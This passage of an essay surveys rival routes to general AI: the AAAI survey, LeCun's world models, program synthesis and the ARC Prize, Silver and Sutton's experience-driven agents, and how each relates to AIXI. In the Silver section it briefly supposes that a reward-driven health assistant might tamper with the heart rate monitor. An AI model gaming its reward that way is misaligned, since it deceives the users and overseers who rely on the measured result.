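Many researchers have doubted that this approach can lead to general AI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. More than 60% thought that a system with human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, working with explicit rules and facts.

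The survey was conducted a year before ARC-AGI-3 existed, and respondents may have understood its terms in quite different ways. If "scaling up" meant only larger networks and more text, they were arguably right, since much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and better harnesses. If it meant neural networks in general, the results since then count against them. The figure for symbolic methods is equally hard to interpret, because a neural network that writes and runs its own programs constantly uses symbols, though probably not in the way most respondents imagined.

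Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, is the best-known critic of language models. One of his arguments is that a small chance of error at each token makes long answers unreliable, as happened with Cyc's long chains of reasoning. This argument assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes, but today's models often do. They also write long proofs that a strict checker accepts, which would hardly be possible if errors built up so quickly.

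More broadly, he argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that works on "world models". These are networks that learn from video and predict an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than every pixel. Such a network can ignore the movement of each leaf on a tree and still predict that a car will turn. To act, the system would try out sequences of actions inside the model and choose the one with the best predicted outcome.

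LeCun's design divides the work between a learned model and a planner, as AIXI does, but has no mixture of programs and no universal prior. Recent results have weakened his case against language models. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it never trained for, and on a simulated two-armed robot it did better than most systems built specifically for robotics.

### Bets on programs and on experience

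Another rival approach is program synthesis, in which a system searches for a program that explains a few examples. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, founded Ndea with Mike Knoop in 2025 to combine program synthesis with neural networks. Of the current approaches, this is the closest to Solomonoff's idea that learning means finding short programs that fit the data.

The neural network makes the search feasible. Suppose that writing the right program takes 60 yes-or-no choices. A blind search would have to try up to $2^{60}$ programs, or about $10^{18}$. If a network gets each choice right 90% of the time, it gets all 60 right with probability $0.9^{60}$, or about once in 550 attempts. With 600 choices, even this network would need more than $10^{27}$ attempts on average, so it has to learn from partial successes instead of starting again each time.

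*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this process a refinement loop and the defining theme of the 2025 contest. A system proposes a program for one task, gets feedback on how well it works, and improves it. Some entries used evolutionary methods to vary the programs. Others instead refined the parameters of a network, and achieved competitive results with only 7 million parameters and no earlier training on other data.

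In 2026 the winning score on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, rose from 24% to 91%. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), also reports that its system used open-source AI and had no internet access. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 36% on the contest's public leaderboard. Small systems can therefore do surprisingly well on puzzles, but the contest doesn't test whether they could also draft a contract or plan a journey.

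David Silver, who worked on MC-AIXI-CTW before AlphaGo, has since backed a different approach. In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that systems which learn from human data will struggle to go beyond what humans know. They want agents to learn mainly from their own long-running interaction with the world, with rewards based on measurable effects. For example, a health assistant might receive a reward when its user's sleep or resting heart rate improves.

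Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue this approach. AIXI describes the same kind of agent, one that learns from a single stream of actions, observations and rewards. But Silver's successes since MC-AIXI-CTW have all used neural networks, and the essay doesn't propose a return to context trees. The approach would also inherit the problem of reward control, because an assistant might find it easier to interfere with the heart rate monitor than to improve anyone's health.

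### What if neural networks stall?

Genewein and colleagues think progress could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but they consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then. If progress stalls, which approach would benefit depends on the cause.

If computing power became too expensive, AIXI-like agents would be affected more than most, because they need far more of it for the same result. If companies ran out of useful human data, the obvious alternative would be learning from experience, probably still with neural networks. AIXI-like methods would have their best chance if the obstacle were continual learning, because a Bayesian mixture such as context-tree weighting updates its predictions after every bit without retraining. But somebody would first have to make such a mixture work on images, sound and language. MC-AIXI-CTW's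 designers considered that unrealistic for their own agent.

Neural networks were out of favour around 2000, when Hutter published his first paper on AIXI. Even then, AIXI attracted only a small group of theorists. Most machine learning researchers turned to methods that ran well on the computers they had, such as graphical models and support vector machines, which sort examples by drawing a boundary between two classes. If neural networks stalled again, the stall would be more likely to help program synthesis, world models or some method nobody has thought of, which a third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected, than AIXI.

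Today's AI models could also help anyone looking for a new method. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was advancing about twice as fast at Anthropic as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research on AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the estimate unsurprising, but notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. This help could make neglected ideas easier to try, including those from AIXI's theory. But it is equally available to people who want to improve neural networks, and they have far more computers to experiment with.
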